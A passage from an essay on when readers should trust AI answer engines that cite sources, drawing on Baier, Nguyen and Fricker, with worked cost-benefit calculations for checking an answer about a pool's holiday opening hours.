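By this standard Ana can't trust an answer engine, because it has no goodwill to rely on. She might trust the company that runs it, or only rely on the company's wish to keep customers, as Baier says we may rely on a shopkeeper's concern for profits. But "discretion" is a good word for what Ana gives up when she accepts an answer, because the engine selects which pages to use and which to leave out. A link seems to return some of that control, since she could use it to check the engine's work.

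When people offer to have their work checked, the offer is itself evidence that the work is good. A builder who says "ask my last three clients" takes a risk if his work was bad, so good builders make that offer more readily than bad ones. A customer can reasonably trust him a little more for making it, even if she never phones anyone. An answer engine has no such risk, because it adds links to right and wrong answers alike and can't be embarrassed when one fails. If readers respond to links as they would to the builder's offer, they will be reassured by something that carries very little information about whether the answer is right. No experiment has tested this explanation, but it would fit the finding that readers' trust rises slightly when links are present, even though few readers click them.

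In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, C. Thi Nguyen uses a broader notion of trust, which covers objects as well as people. To trust an information source on a subject, Nguyen argues, is to have an attitude of not questioning its claims about that subject. We accept each claim at once and resist reconsidering it. People with limited time and attention need to trust many things this way, from the ground they walk on to their online calendars. It takes more than a minor doubt to make us start questioning something we trust.

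A reader can know that AI makes mistakes and still accept the answer in front of her. Nguyen imagines Esi, a researcher who studies how unreliable memory is. Esi doubts human memory in general, including her own, but she never questions what she remembers having for breakfast, so she still trusts her memory. A notice that "AI can make mistakes" raises the same general doubt, which readers can accept without questioning any particular answer.

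Nguyen also discusses climbers. A beginner may have read all about the strength of modern ropes and still worry about hers until she has practised falling so often that she no longer thinks about it. Readers probably come to trust an answer engine in a similar way, through long use without obvious trouble. But a climber learns at once if the rope fails, while someone who reads the wrong date for a battle may repeat it for years. Readers can therefore stop questioning an engine that never earned their trust, and a row of links under each answer makes it easier to stop, because the sources always seem easy to check.

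Checking a person can also be rude. *Baier's Hume* reports Baier's view that trust can go wrong when someone constantly tests the person they trust, or never checks for fear of insulting them. Ana can't insult an answer engine, so checking its answer takes only time and effort.

### If somebody else will check

Ana might think an answer with links is safer even if she never opens them. She might reason that anyone can check the answer, so somebody probably has, and any mistake would have been corrected quickly.

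It is reasonable to trust a printed railway timetable without checking it. Thousands of passengers use the same timetable, those who miss a train because of a misprint complain, and the company issues a correction. This process works only if people check the statement, recognize the error and report it, somebody corrects it, and later readers receive the corrected version.

Most of these conditions are doubtful for AI answers. Suppose 10,000 people see the same wrong answer, 1% of them open a source, a fifth of those notice the mistake, and one in twenty of those who notice report it. The company would then get one report. If only 40 people ask about the pool's Easter hours, the expected number of reports is 0.004, or one for every 250 such errors. The second and third rates are guesses, but they would have to be far too low for anyone to be likely to have noticed and reported the error in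 Ana's answer. Even a prompt report might not reach the company until Tuesday.

Readers may not have seen the same answer, since AI Overviews change so often. Sadeddine and colleagues note that a language model can also tailor its answer to the user, so correcting one version may not fix the next. They also point out that when users of a traditional search engine reject the first result and open a different one, their choice helps the company improve its ranking. Readers dissatisfied with a single written answer have no other result to choose, and the company learns much less if they just leave.

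The argument works better for the linked page. Everyone who opens the council's timetable sees the same one, and if it is wrong, swimmers who find the pool closed will phone the council. Their complaints make the timetable more reliable, but they don't make the engine's summary of it more reliable.

Because cited answers can be checked, researchers can measure how often an engine's sources support its statements, and a company that expects such an audit has a reason to improve. This can raise the quality of answers generally, including those nobody checks. But it doesn't mean that anyone has checked Ana's answer, and if every reader left the checking to others, no reader would do it.

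### When a check is worth the trouble

Whether Ana should check for herself depends on four quantities. A check is worthwhile if:

Chance of error × chance that checking finds it × cost of the error > cost of checking

Suppose the engine is wrong 10% of the time and opening a link catches 70% of its errors. Checking then prevents a mistake in 7% of cases. If a check takes two minutes, it is worth doing when a mistake would waste more than about 29 minutes (2 ÷ 0.07). By that measure, it is worth checking the opening hours of a pool an hour's drive away, but not who won a football match if the question is idle.

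The chance of catching an error depends on the kind of check. A page that the engine chose because it agrees with the answer will often repeat the mistake. The figures below are invented, but the comparison would also hold for a fairly wide range of other figures. All three rows assume a 10% chance of error.

| Check | Time | Errors it catches | Pays if a mistake would cost more than |
|---|---|---|---|
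| Open a link to the council's current timetable | 2 minutes | 70% | 29 minutes |
| Open a link chosen because it agrees | 2 minutes | 20% | 100 minutes |
| Phone the pool | 5 minutes | 95% | 53 minutes |

If the link leads to the timetable, phoning is the better choice only when a mistake would waste more than two hours. Opening the link is never the better choice when it leads to a page chosen because it agrees with the answer, since phoning does more good whenever the stakes are high enough to justify the click.

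A wasted two-hour coach trip for thirty schoolchildren would take up 60 hours of their time in total, so the phone call would be worth making even if the engine were wrong only once in 600 answers. The same comparison applies to a drug dose, although the harm isn't measured in minutes, and checking will nearly always be worth the few minutes it takes.

The rule leaves out one harm and one benefit of checking. Checking can make a reader abandon a correct answer, for instance if she opens last year's timetable, so she should subtract the expected harm of such false alarms from the value of checking. But she also learns something about the engine's record from each check. The reader who thought the engine was right 97% of the time would have learned otherwise by checking a few answers she had no particular reason to doubt.

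### Why the average can be the wrong number

The chance of error is the least certain quantity in the rule. An overall error rate of 10% may be accurate for hardly any of the questions people ask. The engine described earlier gets ordinary opening hours right 95 times in 100, but holiday hours only 60 times in 100. If people ask it six ordinary questions for every holiday question, its average error rate is 10%, even though the rate is 5% for ordinary questions and 40% for holiday ones.

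| Question | Error rate | A two-minute check pays if a mistake would cost more than |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 5% | 57 minutes |
| Average of all questions | 10% | 29 minutes |
| Public holiday | 40% | 7 minutes |

If the pool is five minutes away, a wasted trip takes Ana ten minutes. She should check if she goes by the rate for holidays, but not if she goes by the average.

Fricker makes the same point about people. Someone who is notoriously inaccurate can still be right about what is on the table in front of them, and a normally reliable person may be unreliable about something they are emotionally involved in. She doubts that we can learn much from the reliability of testimony as a whole, and expects any useful generalizations to be about particular subjects or kinds of speaker.

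Published audits give only a rough idea of how likely a cited answer is to be wrong. They average over whatever questions the researchers chose, and most measure whether the sources support the answer, not whether it is true. Nobody publishes an error rate for something as specific as the holiday hours of municipal pools, so readers have to adjust the average using what they know about how such answers go wrong. An error is more likely if the facts changed recently, if the question concerns an exception to a general rule, or if few pages cover the subject.

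Ana should also raise her estimate of the chance of error if the answer conflicts with what she already knows. Fricker calls a clash between a trustworthy report and strong evidence from elsewhere a "Humean collision", after the philosopher David Hume, and insists on assessing the two separately before weighing them against each other. Suppose the engine is right 90% of the time, whether the pool is open or closed, and the pool opens on only one Easter Monday in ten. Over 100 Easter Mondays, the engine would correctly report the pool as open on nine of the ten days it was open, and wrongly report it as open on nine of the 90 days it was closed. So when Ana reads that the pool is open, the chance of error is 50%, not 10%, and a two-minute check is worthwhile if a mistake would waste more than six minutes of her time.
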